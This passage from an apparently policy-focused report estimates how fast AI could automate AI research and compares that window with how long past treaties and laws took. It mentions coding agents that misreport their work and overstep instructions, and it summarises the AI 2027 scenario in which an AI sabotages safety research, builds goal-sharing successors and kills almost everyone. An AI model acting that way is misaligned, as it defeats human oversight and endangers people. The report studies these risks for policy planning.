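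Most estimates of r are too low because they cover only pre-training, the long first stage when a model learns from large quantities of text. They miss gains from later training, better prompts and software that lets a model use tools. Individual improvements of this kind have often helped as much as using five times the training compute would have, at least on particular tasks. Eth and Davidson thought that including these gains could raise r by up to a factor of two, and that counting entirely new abilities might double it again.

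Two other problems could bias the estimates of r in either direction. The estimates measure how efficiently companies train models, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently it runs them. The estimates also count gains in AI's intelligence as increases in the amount of AI, as the growth law does. Counting intelligence separately could raise r, but it could also lower it, because AI's intelligence has plausibly grown more slowly than its effective compute.

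### Whether researchers can replace chips

The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily a company can replace one input to research with another. If chips become 1% cheaper relative to researchers' pay, a company that minimizes its costs will use σ% more computing power per researcher. When σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, so enough extra researchers can make up for missing chips. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of either limits research however much the company has of the other.

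*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) derives the condition for a software explosion in each case. The table rewrites these conditions in terms of r and shows how much research input a company gets by adding researchers to a fixed stock of chips. The numbers are calculated with a compute weight γ of one half in research.

| σ | Input with 10 times the researchers | Input with 1,000 times the researchers | What an explosion requires |
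|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | 330 times | r above 1 |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times | (1 − γ) × r above 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times | Ideas that get easier to find as software improves |
| 0 | No change | No change | Ideas that get easier to find as software improves |

Whitfill and Wu consider the condition in the last two rows implausible because, if ideas became easier to find, a fixed team of humans could set off an explosion without any AI.

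Even if σ is exactly 1, most of the support for an explosion disappears. Ho and Whitfill put γ, the share of research spending that goes to computing, at about two thirds. An explosion then requires r above 3, but their central estimates are at most 1.9. Only the top of the interval for language models, which ends at 3.212, exceeds 3.

Whitfill and Wu collected figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, 27 company-years in all. They compared each company's computing power per employee with the price of computing relative to wages. Computing became much cheaper, and companies used far more of it per employee. They estimated σ at 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which suggests that computing and researchers are good substitutes.

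Their other version assumes that researchers learn most from experiments nearly as large as the company's biggest training run, so it measures how many experiments of that size a company could afford. Because training runs grew so quickly, each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though each arithmetic operation became cheaper. This version gave a σ of −0.10 (standard error 0.18). σ can't be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

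Neither result is reliable enough to settle the question. If raw computing power were the right measure, adding the size of the training run should not have changed σ, but it reversed the conclusion. However, the version with large experiments has weaker data. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute by company and year, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant in the data, which therefore provides little evidence of how companies trade experiments against staff. They warn that the estimate could be badly wrong for this reason.

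The one-third figure is in doubt. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research and development computing for final training runs in 2024 and 90% for experiments. A share that changed over time would affect the estimate of σ, though an error that stayed the same every year would not.

Eth and Davidson gave several reasons in Forethought's report to expect AI researchers to get around a shortage of chips:

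- Better software makes each experiment cheaper.
- Researchers can learn from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power.
- A large supply of AI labour could catch bugs before an experiment starts, stop failing experiments early and analyse each result in more depth.
- Companies could concentrate on work that needs little computing, such as prompting and tools.

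Reducing the compute each experiment needs wouldn't help if experiments have to be close in size to the largest training run, because better software increases the effective size of both equally. The evidence from GPT-4 is also weaker than it looks, because Whitfill and Wu's model allows for small experiments that stand in for large ones, and a constant gain from them doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. To change those conditions, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones. The other two replies are stronger, though nobody has measured how much such methods could help.

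Historical evidence gives some support to Davidson's side. The ratio of computing power to researchers has changed by several orders of magnitude without research stalling, which would be surprising if the two were strict complements. This evidence is weaker if the input that matters is the number of large experiments, which may have changed much less.

The value of σ also affects whether a government could limit software progress by restricting chips. If σ is near zero, full automation would give a company a limited burst of progress, and the pace would then depend on experiments. Preventing companies from adding chips would keep that limit in place. If σ is well above 1 and r is above 1, software progress could keep accelerating even if nobody bought another chip.

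### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as software improving at a faster percentage rate the better it already is, with staff and chips held fixed. This could begin before AI can do all of a company's research.

They express the condition as a product:

return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of capability to software > 1

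The return to research is essentially r, with effort defined to include people, experiments and the computing power that runs AI researchers. One analysis sets it at 1, because software efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. To measure how capability responds to software, the analysis uses Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores, on which each doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

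The loop sustains itself if those 4.5 points are enough to double research effort, since an r of 1 then gives another doubling of software. That requires each point to raise research productivity by about 15%. Cunningham and colleagues use engineers' reports of how much AI helps them to estimate that each point has added about 9% since coding agents arrived. At that rate, a doubling of software multiplies research effort by about 1.5, which leads to about 0.6 of another doubling. They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, but that it has been getting stronger.

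This conclusion depends on r, the return to research, being close to 1. The observed 9% would be enough if r were above 1.7. The same paper lists several estimates of how fast software improves. The next table uses each of them in place of a yearly tripling, with research effort still tripling every year.

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | What the estimate covers | r | Productivity gain needed per index point |
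|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Pre-training at small scale | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5 times | Pre-training at the largest scale | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times | Pre-training | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | All stages of development | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times | All stages of development | 2.1 | 7% |

The loop is not self-sustaining on the first four estimates but already is on the last, one of the most recent. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than before while software is not, r is lower than estimated in the table. The 9% is also uncertain because it relies on staff's estimates of their own productivity.

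In a note published by METR (2026), two of the economists, Cunningham and Whitfill, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. If the loop's strength were 0.6, a company ordered to freeze its staff and chips would see its progress gradually slow. If the strength passed 1, progress would keep accelerating despite the freeze, so a policymaker who waited for proof that the loop had become self-sustaining could no longer use a freeze to slow it.

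Even an acceleration that passes the threshold might not last. Suppose training a model involves two kinds of computation that each account for half the cost, and AI can improve only one of them. However efficient that half becomes, the total cost can't fall by more than half. Progress would speed up and then stall until AI learned to improve the other half. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, and expect AI to help most with improvements that are easy to check. The start of a spurt could look the same as the start of an explosion, so an institution that responded to a spurt might act too early.

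### Experiments and data that would narrow the range

The most useful experiment would give research teams randomly chosen amounts of computing power and compare how much each team improves its software. Ho and Whitfill propose this to test how much research depends on chips. Cunningham and colleagues would also vary the amount of labour, perhaps using AI workers because they cost less than people. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. The survey would share the weakness of other self-reports, but no such estimate exists yet, and it would show whether managers think staff and computing power can substitute for each other.

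Another experiment would test whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. If they do, chips constrain research less. Few organisations outside the leading companies could afford the experiment, because it requires a run at the largest scale. Ho and Whitfill would also test how much software progress comes from better data. If most of it does, an explosion driven by new algorithms looks less likely, although AI might also be able to produce better data.

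METR has already measured both effort and results on a small scale, in a study of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder reports that contributors had made training 33 times faster through 82 successive improvements. METR estimated that each further 1% speedup took people about 16 hours of work, and found that AI agents had contributed little. Repeating the measurement as the record improves would show how quickly ideas get harder to find, at least for a small model.

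AI companies could supply some of the missing evidence without running experiments. They could publish how much computing power they used to train each model since 2024, which would help establish how fast software is improving, and they could separate researchers from other staff in their headcounts. They could also publish the breakdown of research spending that Chan and colleagues ask for, which would help because Cunningham and colleagues found no data on the share spent on running AI researchers.

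## Scenario models and expert forecasts of takeoff length

Until companies publish such data, anyone forecasting takeoff length has to fill the gaps with judgement. The AI Futures Project has done this in the most detail, first in a scenario and then in a simulation that it updated in April and August 2026.

### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a story with numerical forecasts. In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its coding in early 2027 and has a superintelligence about a year later. The milestones in between are only months apart.

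AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview with one of the main authors, explains where those months came from. For each step between two milestones, the forecasters estimated how long OpenBrain's human researchers would need without AI, and how many times faster AI would make the work:

calendar time = time humans alone would need ÷ speed-up from AI

In Lifland's example, whose numbers he recalled only roughly, people would need three years to get from an AI that outperforms every coder to one that outperforms every AI researcher. If the coding AI makes research five times as fast, the step takes about seven months. In the forecast, the speed-up rose gradually between milestones and the stock of chips stayed fixed.

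The speed-up estimates came from rough calculations and surveys, with questions such as how much research would slow down with a tenth of the computing power for experiments. The estimates of how long humans alone would take were closer to guesses. Lifland considers them the method's biggest weakness because it is hard to know how to ask anyone about them.

The story also shows how little time its authors thought people would have. Staff see signs that the AI is sabotaging safety research, someone leaks a memo to the *New York Times*, and a committee of company and government people votes on whether to slow down. In one ending they race on, the AI builds successors that share its goals, and it kills almost everyone in 2030, long after the point of no return. In the other ending they slow down, but their lead over China gives them only a few months, and their safety fixes happen to work. Lifland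 says the authors tried to write a slowdown that didn't depend on solving the problem in two or three months, but couldn't make the geopolitics realistic.

The group has since compared the story with events. In April 2026, Kokotajlo (2026) put real progress at about 65% of the story's pace, and in August the AI Futures Project put it at roughly 70–90%. At 75%, a milestone set for the start of 2027 would arrive in mid-2027. Some predictions failed; for example, China has not merged its AI projects into a national effort. The group also doubts that leading American companies are as secure as OpenBrain is at this stage of the story. These comparisons cover only the run-up to the takeoff, so they are not evidence that the takeoff itself would last a year.

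### The AI Futures Model

Outside critics, including Peter Johnson and a blogger who writes as titotal, pointed out faults in the scenario's forecasting model, and the group found others itself. The model assumed that an AI that doubled the speed of research would permanently double the growth rate of software, even though ideas get harder to find. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced it with the AI Futures Model, which put the median date for full coding automation about three to five years later.

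The new simulation has three stages. The first runs from the present to AC. It extrapolates METR's time horizon, then adjusts for slower growth in chips and staff and for the help AI already gives researchers. It also allows horizon growth to accelerate. Lifland thinks this has to happen eventually, because an AI that beats humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon.

The second stage runs from AC to SAR. It goes faster if automated coding greatly speeds up research, if the AI already has good research taste when AC arrives, and if that taste improves quickly. In the third stage, AI researchers improve themselves until they reach TED-AI, then ASI, and finally the limits of intelligence.

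In the later stages, taste matters more than coding because limited compute caps the gains from faster coding. Lifland recalls that even unlimited coding speeds up research only about 15-fold in the model. Better taste makes each experiment more useful, so an AI with five times the taste gets five times as much research out of the same chips.

Lifland describes the resulting loop with two numbers, M and β. When software becomes ten times as efficient, research effort grows by a factor of 10^M, because more efficient software gives the AI better taste. Making software ten times as efficient requires accumulated research to grow by a factor of 10^β. If M is larger than β, progress accelerates even with no new chips. The ratio M ÷ β corresponds to r in the growth law, so each doubling of research speed takes 2^(β/M − 1) times as long as the one before.

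The AI Futures Project reports how the length of each doubling changes in its old and new models. The table adds the implied ratio and, for illustration, how long it would take for research to become 32 times as fast if the first doubling took four months.

| Case | M ÷ β | Each doubling compared with the one before | Five doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* forecast | About 2.1 | 70% | 11 months |
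| No acceleration or slowing | 1 | 100% | 20 months |
| AI Futures Model, median | About 0.8 | 120% | 30 months |

In the new model's median case, taste alone can't sustain an accelerating takeoff. But the doublings get shorter in 38% of simulations, and in 17% they shrink at least as fast as in *AI 2027*. The full model also includes new chips and some continuing gains from coding, so its takeoffs are faster than the table suggests.

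The evidence about taste is thin. The group asked people in the field how much more valuable the best researcher's experiments are than the median researcher's. It then assumed that AI's taste would improve similarly to how AI had moved from ordinary to top human performance in other fields. Lifland said that essentially nobody had published research on how fast AI's taste improves. In August 2026, after seeing an unpublished evaluation by P-Zero Research, he raised his median estimates of the best researcher's multiplier over the median researcher, from 3.7 to 4, and of how fast AI's taste improves, by about a tenth. These small changes affect M, which determines whether the loop accelerates.

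### Lifland's chances for the step to superintelligence

Lifland ran the December 2025 model with his own settings and then adjusted the results to get his personal forecast of the time from AC to ASI.

| Time from AC to ASI | Model | Lifland's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| Under 3 years | 43% | 60% |
| 3 years or more | 57% | 40% |

He forecast a shorter takeoff than the model mainly because it leaves out AI's effect on hardware research, chip production and the wider economy. These respond more slowly than software, so he changed the three-year chance by 17 points and the one-year chance by only four, though he thought a year might be enough for them to matter. In many of the model's slower runs, progress stalls until the company gets more chips, and AI that speeds up chip production would end the stall sooner. He also expected companies with vast amounts of AI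 labour to switch to research that needs fewer experiments.

Lifland thought that mistakes in the model would, on balance, make its takeoffs too fast, but that the reasons for a shorter takeoff were stronger. By contrast, he made his forecast for the date of AC later, partly to allow for unknown errors in the model.

On his figures, an institution that started responding the day AC arrived and needed 13 months would finish after ASI arrived in a little over 30% of cases. In the AXRP interview, he gave a median of two years from AC to ASI and an 80th percentile of ten years or a bit more. The usable window could be much shorter than any of these figures, because people may lose control of the research when SAR arrives.

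### The 2026 updates

In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for AC from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Progress on coding tasks had been faster than they expected. Kokotajlo now thought METR's time horizon was doubling every four months instead of every five and a half. He also cut his estimate of the horizon AC requires from three years of human work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

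Their medians for TED-AI also moved about a year and a half sooner, so the gap between the medians stayed roughly the same, and the update mostly shortened the time left to prepare. But in this model, the assumptions that make AC arrive early also tend to make the takeoff fast. Among runs in which a superhuman coder arrives in 2027, 35% have doublings that shrink faster than in *AI 2027*, compared with 17% of all runs. If the correlation is real, people would have the least time to prepare for the shortest takeoffs. Kokotajlo isn't sure it is. He suspects a late takeoff could also be extremely fast, because companies would have accumulated enormous numbers of chips by then.

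The August update added the time needed to train each new model, which is part of what Ord calls the generation time. This makes takeoffs somewhat slower and very fast ones less likely. The group first worked on the change for Plan A, its proposal to delay superintelligence to 2040, which Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July. The group acknowledges in a footnote that the model may be missing other delays of this kind.

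Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecast in August, made his own corrections to the time from AC to TED-AI. He represented hardware automation by capping each simulated takeoff at two, five or ten years, or not at all, with equal probability. He represented unknown sequential steps by giving a quarter of the runs a minimum length of six months. The caps and the minimum are his own rough guesses. They narrow the range by shortening some very long takeoffs and lengthening some very short ones.

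The update also clarified that the forecasts assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. This is the right assumption for estimating how long people would have to intervene if they had not yet acted.

To date AC, the group no longer relies on time horizons alone. Its preferred method extrapolates uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers, and assumes that the part of uplift above 1 grows exponentially:

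months until AC = doubling time × log₂((uplift at AC − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo put present uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and uplift at AC at 20, which gives about 21 months. Other inputs give very different results. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Starting from 1.04 and keeping Kokotajlo's other figures gives about 44 months. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in April, and the group derived a doubling time of 3.5 months from their surveys. Using those two figures instead gives only nine months.

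A third method extrapolates AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date for AC, which he took as some reason for more confidence. But he and his colleagues chose the parameters for all three, and they admit that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views. The agreement would be stronger evidence if separate groups had reached it.

### Where the 18 months come from

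*How to pace the US frontier*, a 2026 post by the AI Futures Project, proposes American regulations, including one under which outside assessors would estimate the risk at each AI company. In the post's example, the assessors judge that a full-speed takeoff would take 1.5 years from AC to TED-AI and carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. The post gives these numbers "for the sake of example" and expresses high uncertainty about takeoff speed.

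The 18-month figure is therefore a judgement, though a reasonable one given the group's other forecasts, such as the median of 1.25 years that Lifland gave AXRP for the same step. It is unrelated to the year and a half in the April update, which is how far the date of TED-AI moved.

An institution that needs 13 months to respond would have only two to spare with Lifland's 15 months, instead of five.

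### METR's simpler model

In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026), Thomas Kwa wanted to see how many of the AI Futures Model's conclusions would hold in a simpler model. His model has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. One of the 33, the "doubling difficulty growth factor", sets how much easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. Kwa found that changing it could move the date of AC from 2028 to 2049.

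Lifland told AXRP that he set this parameter by asking how much harder it would be for an AI to go from one-minute to five-minute tasks than from 100-year to 500-year tasks. He thought the second jump was easier, because an AI that can manage a century of work already has nearly all the planning skills it needs. He then chose a value that roughly matched his answers and gave some weight to past data. When the interviewer asked whether someone with different intuitions could defend a date of 2045 just as well, Lifland called the problem unavoidable until forecasters agree on a better trend. By August, the group had cited disagreement over this parameter as one reason to look for other methods.

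Kwa's model does not use time horizons. As in the lower limit of Davidson's formula, AI that can do a share f of AI research makes human labour 1 ÷ (1 − f) times as productive. The share follows an S-shaped curve that never reaches 100%, and each step in the table requires effective compute to grow by the same factor. Kwa thought this factor was between 4.5 and 67.

| Share of AI research that AI can do | How many times as far human labour goes |
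|---|---|
| 50% | 2 |
| 73% | 3.7 |
| 88% | 8.4 |
| 95% | 21 |
| 98% | 56 |
| 99.3% | 149 |

The table shows gradual progress, with no point at which people suddenly become unnecessary. An official would therefore have to choose which row marks the start of the takeoff.

Kwa's main result is that AI research becomes more than 99% automated in late 2032, although he later gives the median as mid-2032. He assumed that AI could do between a quarter and a half of AI research in January 2026, so going from there to 99% takes about six and a half years. Davidson's median for a similar interval, from 20% to 100% of AI research, was 4.3 years.

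Even with the conservative assumptions Kwa chose, research output is 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035 in most of his simulations. He argues that superhuman AI researchers will arrive before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. But his parameters are educated guesses, and he spent only about 15 hours on the work. The model also doesn't forecast what happens after superhuman AI researchers arrive. It has no separate quantity for research taste, so the takeoff could be faster than his curve if superhuman taste made research far more efficient.

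Both models therefore support the view that AI will do nearly all AI research within about a decade, unless something stops it. Only the AI Futures Model estimates how fast AI would then reach superintelligence, and Kokotajlo trusts that estimate less than the model's date for AC.

### Why subtracting two dates doesn't give the interval

Most large surveys and forecasting platforms ask when some milestone will arrive. The difference between the median dates for two milestones can be far from the median time between them.

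Lifland gave AXRP an example from his own forecasts, in which his median date for TED-AI was three years after his median date for AC, but his median for the time between them was only 1.25 years. He explained that the TED-AI forecast adds two long-tailed distributions, one for the date of AC and one for the time from AC to TED-AI.

Suppose, for example, that AC is equally likely to arrive in 2028, 2030 or 2032. Whenever it arrives, TED-AI has a two-thirds chance of following one year later and a one-third chance of following six years later.

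| AC arrives | TED-AI if the step takes 1 year (two chances in three) | TED-AI if the step takes 6 years (one chance in three) |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 2029 | 2034 |
| 2030 | 2031 | 2036 |
| 2032 | 2033 | 2038 |

The step from AC to TED-AI takes one year in most cases, so the median interval is one year. The median dates are three years apart, 2030 for AC and 2033 for TED-AI, because occasional long takeoffs pull the median date of TED-AI later without changing the length of a typical takeoff.

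This mistake could lead a government to overestimate how much time it has to respond. If its response took 13 months, Lifland's three-year gap between medians would suggest 23 months to spare, but his median interval would leave two months. To avoid the error, forecasters have to ask about the interval directly or record its length in every simulated run, as the AI Futures Project does.

The tails are long partly because companies can't keep increasing their chips and staff at today's rate. According to a reply on the AI Futures Project's blog, this growth slows in the model's later years, so if AC doesn't arrive soon, its possible dates spread over many more years.

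### Surveys and forecasting platforms

Small changes in wording also produce very different answers in surveys of dates. In a 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, the median answer from AI academics was 2047 for unaided machines outperforming humans in every possible task and 2116 for the full automation of all human occupations. The 69-year gap is a doubtful estimate of takeoff length. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every job. Some of the gap could reflect the time it takes to change workplaces, but the AI Futures Project notes that answers varied greatly depending on whether respondents gave the probability of a milestone by a given year or the year for a given probability.

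Forecasting platforms gave much earlier dates. In December 2025, an aggregate of questions on Metaculus and Manifold, where members of the public forecast events, gave a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost everything people can, by 2030. Estimates from Anthropic and OpenAI were earlier, around 2027 or 2028. Whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2047 affects how long people have to prepare, but neither date determines how quickly AI would pass from one level to the next.

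The AI Futures Project concludes that most experts haven't thought hard about forecasting AGI, and that forecasting what follows full automation is an even newer field. Its own forecasts therefore carry more weight than they would in a mature field, even though a handful of people chose their parameters.

### Forecasters who expect a slower takeoff

Some people accept that AI will automate AI research but doubt that this would speed up progress much. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues find empirical support for rapid progress towards full automation but consider its effect on AI's capabilities less clear. If the doubters are right, AC could arrive on schedule and a long window for intervention would follow. The estimate of returns to software research based on OpenAI's spending and staff numbers was slightly below 1, which is compatible with this view.

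A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) holds a milder version, with an earlier date for AC than Lifland's and a later one for TED-AI. The commenter had given different dates in a previous comment and admitted that the views weren't very stable on reflection.

Kokotajlo gives a reason to expect slower progress even before AC. Companies began to expand reinforcement learning sharply in 2024, which may explain why AI has improved faster since then. They can't keep expanding it at that rate once it takes up most of their training compute, so progress may fall back towards its long-run average. In December 2025, he thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not, although by April he had brought forward his date for AC. He also said AI may still be far from human level at learning continuously and from little data, though he wasn't sure that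 automating AI research requires either.

Halstead also raises the possibility that the hard part of automating research will be getting AI to report honestly and stay within its instructions. Companies already get less out of their coding agents because the agents misreport their work and overstep instructions. If these problems are harder to fix than technical skill is to improve, uplift could grow more slowly than the trend suggests. A takeoff that stalled for this reason would give people more time and give companies a commercial motive to solve a safety problem.

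Lifland himself puts a 40% chance on ASI arriving at least three years after AC. He considers slow takeoffs less urgent to analyse, because people would still have time to deal with them later.

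## How long treaties and laws have taken

The forecasts in the last section range from under one year to more than ten years between full coding automation and superintelligence. Whether governments could use that time depends on how quickly they can agree on a measure and make it work. Their attempts to limit dangerous technologies since the 1940s show how long this has taken, though none of them happened during an AI takeoff.

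### Six treaties

A treaty goes through four steps. Governments open formal talks, sign a text, ratify it so that it enters into force, and start checking that the others comply. Ratification usually requires a vote in each country's legislature.

The table covers six treaties. The Partial Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty would ban underground tests too. The Non-Proliferation Treaty bars most countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. New START capped American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. The Montreal Protocol phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and the Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons.

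| Treaty | Formal talks began | Signed | In force | Checks working | Months from talks to signature | Months from talks to working checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | October 1958 | August 1963 | October 1963 | October 1963 | 58 | 60 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | August 1965 | July 1968 | March 1970 | February 1972 | 35 | 78 |
| Montreal Protocol | December 1986 | September 1987 | January 1989 | June 1990 | 9 | 42 |
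| Chemical Weapons Convention | March 1980 | January 1993 | April 1997 | June 1997 | 154 | 207 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | January 1994 | September 1996 | Never | October 2006, in part | 32 | 153 |
| New START | May 2009 | April 2010 | February 2011 | April 2011 | 11 | 23 |

Talks begin with the first session of the negotiations that produced the text, except for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, where they begin with the first American draft. The date when checks started working is partly a judgement. For the Chemical Weapons Convention and New START, it is the first inspection. For the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it is when Finland became the first country to accept international inspections under the treaty, and for the Montreal Protocol, it is when members adopted a procedure for dealing with countries that missed their targets. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty has never entered into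 force, but its unfinished monitoring network detected North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006.

The median time from the start of talks to signature is a little under three years, and from the start of talks to working checks a little under six. Each of the six treaties took longer to reach working checks than the 13-month response in this report's worked example. An institution that responds in 13 months would therefore have to do something simpler than negotiate and verify a treaty.

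### Why some were fast

New START took only 11 months to negotiate because the United States and Russia were replacing an agreement they already had. They had opened talks on the original START treaty in 1982, signed it in 1991 and inspected each other's weapons under it for 15 years, so in 2009 the negotiators could reuse its definitions, data exchanges and inspection routines. They still missed their deadline, the old treaty's expiry in December 2009, by four months. Negotiators of an AI treaty would have no existing one to build on.

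The nine months for the Montreal Protocol also followed years of earlier work. Governments began formal discussions on the ozone layer in January 1982, 68 months before the protocol, and signed a framework agreement in 1985. A few countries and companies made most of the chemicals, and the terms were simple. Countries had to freeze production and consumption, then halve both by a set date. Governments could check compliance largely by counting what factories made and what crossed borders.

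The Partial Test Ban Treaty shows how dropping a difficult term can speed up an agreement. For nearly five years, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union couldn't agree on how many inspections each would allow on its territory to check for underground tests. In July 1963, they left underground tests out and finished the text in less than two weeks. They could already detect tests in the atmosphere with their own instruments, so they had no inspection system to build. They then kept testing underground for decades.

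Negotiators could shorten talks on an AI agreement the same way, by covering only what they can already observe, such as the construction of very large data centres. But the software feedback loop runs inside companies, on chips they already have. An agreement that left it out might be quick to sign but do little about the fastest kind of takeoff.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, argues that past agreements between rivals relied on terms they could check, and that cooperation is easier when the shared stake is large and the parties are few. A pause between the two leading AI powers would have both a large shared stake and few parties. Gan also cites research suggesting that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. This could be a serious problem for AI, since an inspector who can confirm that a company isn't training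 a forbidden model may also learn how it trains the permitted ones.

### What slowed the others

The Chemical Weapons Convention took almost 13 years to negotiate. About 40 governments had to agree on inspections of private chemical plants as well as military stores. The United States also insisted on keeping some of its weapons until other countries had joined, a demand it dropped in 1991. The treaty then took more than four years to enter into force, because 65 countries had to ratify it first.

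That waiting period depends on which countries the negotiators require to ratify. The Partial Test Ban Treaty needed only three governments to ratify it and took effect two months after it was signed. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty can't take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, and nine of those ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. An AI agreement that takes effect once the United States and China ratify it could avoid most of this delay, though it wouldn't bind a company that moved its work to a third country.

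When the Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force, officials at the International Atomic Energy Agency, which carries out the treaty's inspections, still had to agree on a standard text for the inspection rules. They finished it in 1971, and each country then had to reach its own agreement with the agency.

### Failed negotiations

All six negotiations in the table produced a text that governments signed, but many others never did. In 1946, the United States proposed putting atomic energy under international control, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan. From 1995 to 2001, governments drafted inspection rules for the treaty that bans biological weapons, but the United States rejected the draft. Diplomats have had a mandate since 1995 to negotiate a ban on making nuclear material for weapons, but have not produced a treaty.

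If these three are added to the table as cases that never reach working checks, the median time to reach them rises from a little under six years to almost 13. The median depends on which cases are selected, but adding failures cannot lower it. Talks on autonomous weapons, the nearest military precedent for AI, began at the UN in 2014 and had not produced a treaty by the end of 2025.

The record may also overstate the delay because diplomats working on most of these treaties weren't facing a threat that would become uncontrollable within months, and they had little reason to hurry.

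### Domestic laws

A government that acts alone doesn't have to persuade a rival. The next table measures time from the proposal for the EU AI Act, from the company failure that prompted each of two American statutes, and from the first official draft of the 2008 bank rescue.

| Law | Clock starts | Enacted | Main duties or powers take effect | Time to enactment | Time to effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
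| EU AI Act | 21 April 2021 | In force 1 August 2024 | 2 December 2027, for many high-risk uses | 39 months | 79 months |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (company accounts) | 2 December 2001 | 30 July 2002 | 15 November 2004, for audits of internal controls at larger companies | 8 months | 35 months |
| Dodd-Frank Act (banking) | 15 September 2008 | 21 July 2010 | 21 July 2015, for limits on banks' trading | 22 months | 82 months |
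| 2008 bank rescue | 20 September 2008 | 3 October 2008 | 28 October 2008, first payments to banks | 13 days | 38 days |

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems by how risky their use is, with strict requirements for systems used in areas such as hiring and policing. ChatGPT appeared 19 months after the European Commission proposed the law, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models, which the proposal had not covered. Those rules began to apply in August 2025.

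Most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed weren't ready. In November 2025, the Commission proposed a delay, which took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 for one group of high-risk systems and August 2028 for the other. By August 2028, more than seven years will have passed since the Commission proposed the Act. The EU postponed the duties in eight months, so the same institutions can act much faster when the change is small and has a deadline.

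The US Congress passed the 2008 financial rescue even faster. The Treasury sent Congress a three-page draft asking for up to $700 billion. The House of Representatives voted it down, share prices fell sharply, and the House passed a revised version four days later. Treasury staff had outlined a rescue plan in April, before the worst of the crisis. Congress gave the money and wide discretion to an existing department that dealt with banks every day. After the plan passed, officials bought shares in banks instead of the bad mortgage assets they had first intended to buy.

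Readers of the AI Futures Project's proposal to regulate the pace of AI development in the United States disagreed about which precedent applies. One argued that an enforceable American rule would take four to six years, since Congress would have to pass a law, fund an agency and wait 12 to 24 months for the agency to consult on a rule, which companies could then challenge in court. The reader doubted that existing emergency powers would be enough, because the Supreme Court had recently ruled that one of them did not permit peacetime tariffs. The reader also said Dodd-Frank took about 15 months after the financial collapse, but it was signed 22 months after Lehman Brothers failed. Another reader replied that Congress has passed emergency bills within days, for instance after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

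Each is right about a different kind of law. A temporary order to AI companies to stop training would resemble the bank rescue, because the government would be giving one instruction to a few known firms. A permanent system of licences and inspections would resemble Dodd-Frank or the AI Act. If a takeoff lasted a year or two, the order might arrive in time, but the permanent system would need to be in place before the takeoff began.

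### Where AI agreements stand

American and Chinese officials held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI in November 2023. Little followed at first, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). At a 2024 meeting in Switzerland, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls on chips. In November 2024, the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

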